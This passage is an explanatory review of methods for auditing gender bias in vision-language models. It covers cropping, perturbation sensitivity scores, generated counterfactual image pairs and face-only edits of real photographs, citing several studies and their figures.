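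The study concerns training data, but test data have the same problem. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, and none for grass, camera angle or who is smiling. Balancing several features at once also requires many images. Ten features that are each present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, so a test set with 50 women and 50 men for each combination would need 102,400 images. Some combinations may not exist in the dataset. An auditor can reasonably balance one or two features that are likely to affect the task, such as the presence of sports equipment in a test about athleticism, but should not describe the result as a comparison in which only gender differs.

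### Cropping to the person

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues cropped pictures to the person. This easily removes most of the background but leaves the person's clothes, pose and anything in their hands. In tests by Meister and colleagues, a model predicting gender scored 75 per cent on COCO from only a filled outline of the person on a black background. It scored 58 per cent even from a stick figure of the pose with its size and position standardised. The poses the model classified most strongly as male were small and active, while those it classified most strongly as female were large and still.

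Cropping can also introduce a difference in image quality. Men fill less of the average picture, so their crops must be enlarged more to reach the same size and tend to look blurrier.

Hirota and colleagues decided against cropping because models in products usually receive whole pictures. This is a good reason not to rely on crops alone, but an auditor can easily test both. If a model has a gap of −12 points on whole pictures and −4 on crops, the surroundings probably contribute much of the gap. If the gap is the same on both, the auditor should look at the person's appearance, clothes and pose instead.

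### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Since nobody can remove every spurious feature, Hirota and colleagues recommend that auditors publish how much a bias score changes when they alter the pictures. They also propose a combined score, in which α is a weight that the auditor chooses:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

In the paper's example, a model with a "Yes" gap of 0.05 and an average change of 10 per cent is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a change of 50 per cent. The arithmetic does not support this. A 10 per cent change takes the first model's gap to 0.045 or 0.055, while a 50 per cent change takes the second's to 0.015 or 0.045, so the second model's gap is never larger than the first's.

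The combined score depends on α too. With α = 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the second looks better. They tie at α = 2, and the first looks better only above that. Readers would learn more from the gaps themselves:

| | Original | Objects blacked out | Empty patches blacked out | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" gap (made-up example) | −6.0 points | −3.5 points | −5.8 points | −6.3 points |

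A table like this, with margins of error added, shows the direction and size of each change. Here, the objects seem to account for some of the gap, because blacking out empty patches had almost no effect.

### Generated pairs that differ only in gender

The most straightforward way to estimate a direct effect is to show the model two pictures that differ only in the person's gender. Such pairs are very rare among real photographs, so researchers generate them. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) uses sets of generated everyday scenes that show a Black or white man or woman against a similar background, and reports significant differences in models' responses. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger dataset, with 171,000 image-text pairs left after filtering a deliberately oversized set of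 generated images.

Filtering usually includes checking that each picture shows the intended gender. *GenderBias-VL* (2024), for example, discards pairs that fail this check. But two pictures can pass and still differ in much more than gender. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) found that changing the gender word in a prompt also changed the objects and the layout.

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, measured these unwanted differences in four image generators. They asked for "a man" or "a woman" working in each of 20 occupations and started each pair from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. The generators drew the requested gender in at least 97 per cent of the pictures. But they more often showed men doing the job and women posing or idle, and they gave men more of the tools. Women also smiled more and looked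 younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the generators.

These pairs were meant to remove cues that correlate with gender, such as a handbag or a racket, but the generator has introduced others. An auditor who used the pairs to test for occupational bias would get a misleading result. A model might recognise the man as a chef because he is cooking, and fail to recognise the woman because she is smiling at the camera.

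The pose difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. In plain portraits, both women and men posed, so testing a generator only on portraits would miss the difference. A language model with image input produced the descriptions behind these findings, but results from a second model on a sample of 800 images showed every main difference in the same direction.

Editing one picture to change the person's gender works better than generating each picture separately. When Chakraborty and colleagues edited the picture of the man into one of a woman, only 2 to 5 per cent of the occupation-related differences in pose, activity and objects remained. They also developed a method that uses the average of the "man" and "woman" prompts in the early steps, which determine the layout, and then switches to the prompt for the requested gender. This method removed 58 to 72 per cent of those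 differences, but only 29 to 40 per cent of the age gap.

Image-editing models can introduce stereotypes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested portrait-editing models and found that they often lightened people's skin. Two of the models frequently changed people's apparent gender to match the stereotype for a job when given prompts about occupations.

### Editing only the face in real photographs

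Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, kept as much of the real photograph as possible. They took eight photographs for each of six occupations and used an image editor to change only the face, making versions of each photograph that showed a woman and a man from each of five ethnic groups, 480 pictures in all. Every picture was edited, so an edited picture of a woman was never compared with an unedited picture of a man.

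The intended gender and ethnicity were both recognisable in all but about ten of the pictures (97.9 per cent). The team also checked whether changes of expression or a mismatch between face and body could explain the results, and found similar patterns with a different image editor.

Gender gaps remained. Models favoured the man when choosing which of two versions of a person earned more, and the woman when choosing whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. The team asked each question twice, reversing the order of the pictures, and kept only consistent answers. This removed 19.2 per cent of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer. When models chose a salary band for one person, GPT-5 had the largest gap in favour of men. For education, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 favoured women, while Qwen3-VL favoured men.

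Chen's team also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on these pictures with its answers on ordinary photographs from another test set, VisBias. They measured how much the answers for each gender differed from the answers for everyone, with 0 meaning no difference.

| | Ordinary photographs | Face-only edits |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, women | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Salary, men | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Education, women | 4.0 | 0.8 |
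| Education, men | 7.0 | 0.8 |

The differences are smaller when the scene stays the same, which is consistent with clothes and backgrounds having caused part of the original gap. But the two sets also contain different people and photographs, so the table does not show exactly how much the scene contributed. A fairer comparison would use unedited originals of the same kind of picture, with enough of them to measure the gap before editing.

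Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also change a person's apparent age, hair or collar. Comparing the pictures measures the effect of making the face look female or male while leaving the rest of the body unchanged, which is narrower than the effect of perceived gender as a whole. A woman's face above a man's suit may also be an unusual input for a model. The 480 pictures come from only 48 photographs, so the results provide little evidence about other jobs and settings.

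An auditor who makes such pairs should have people compare the two versions for age, expression, pose and image quality, without telling them what the test is about. It also helps to edit some of the men into other men and some of the women into other women. If a model's answers change as much between two men as between a man and a woman, the editing or the individual face may be the cause, and the pairs are not yet evidence of gender bias.
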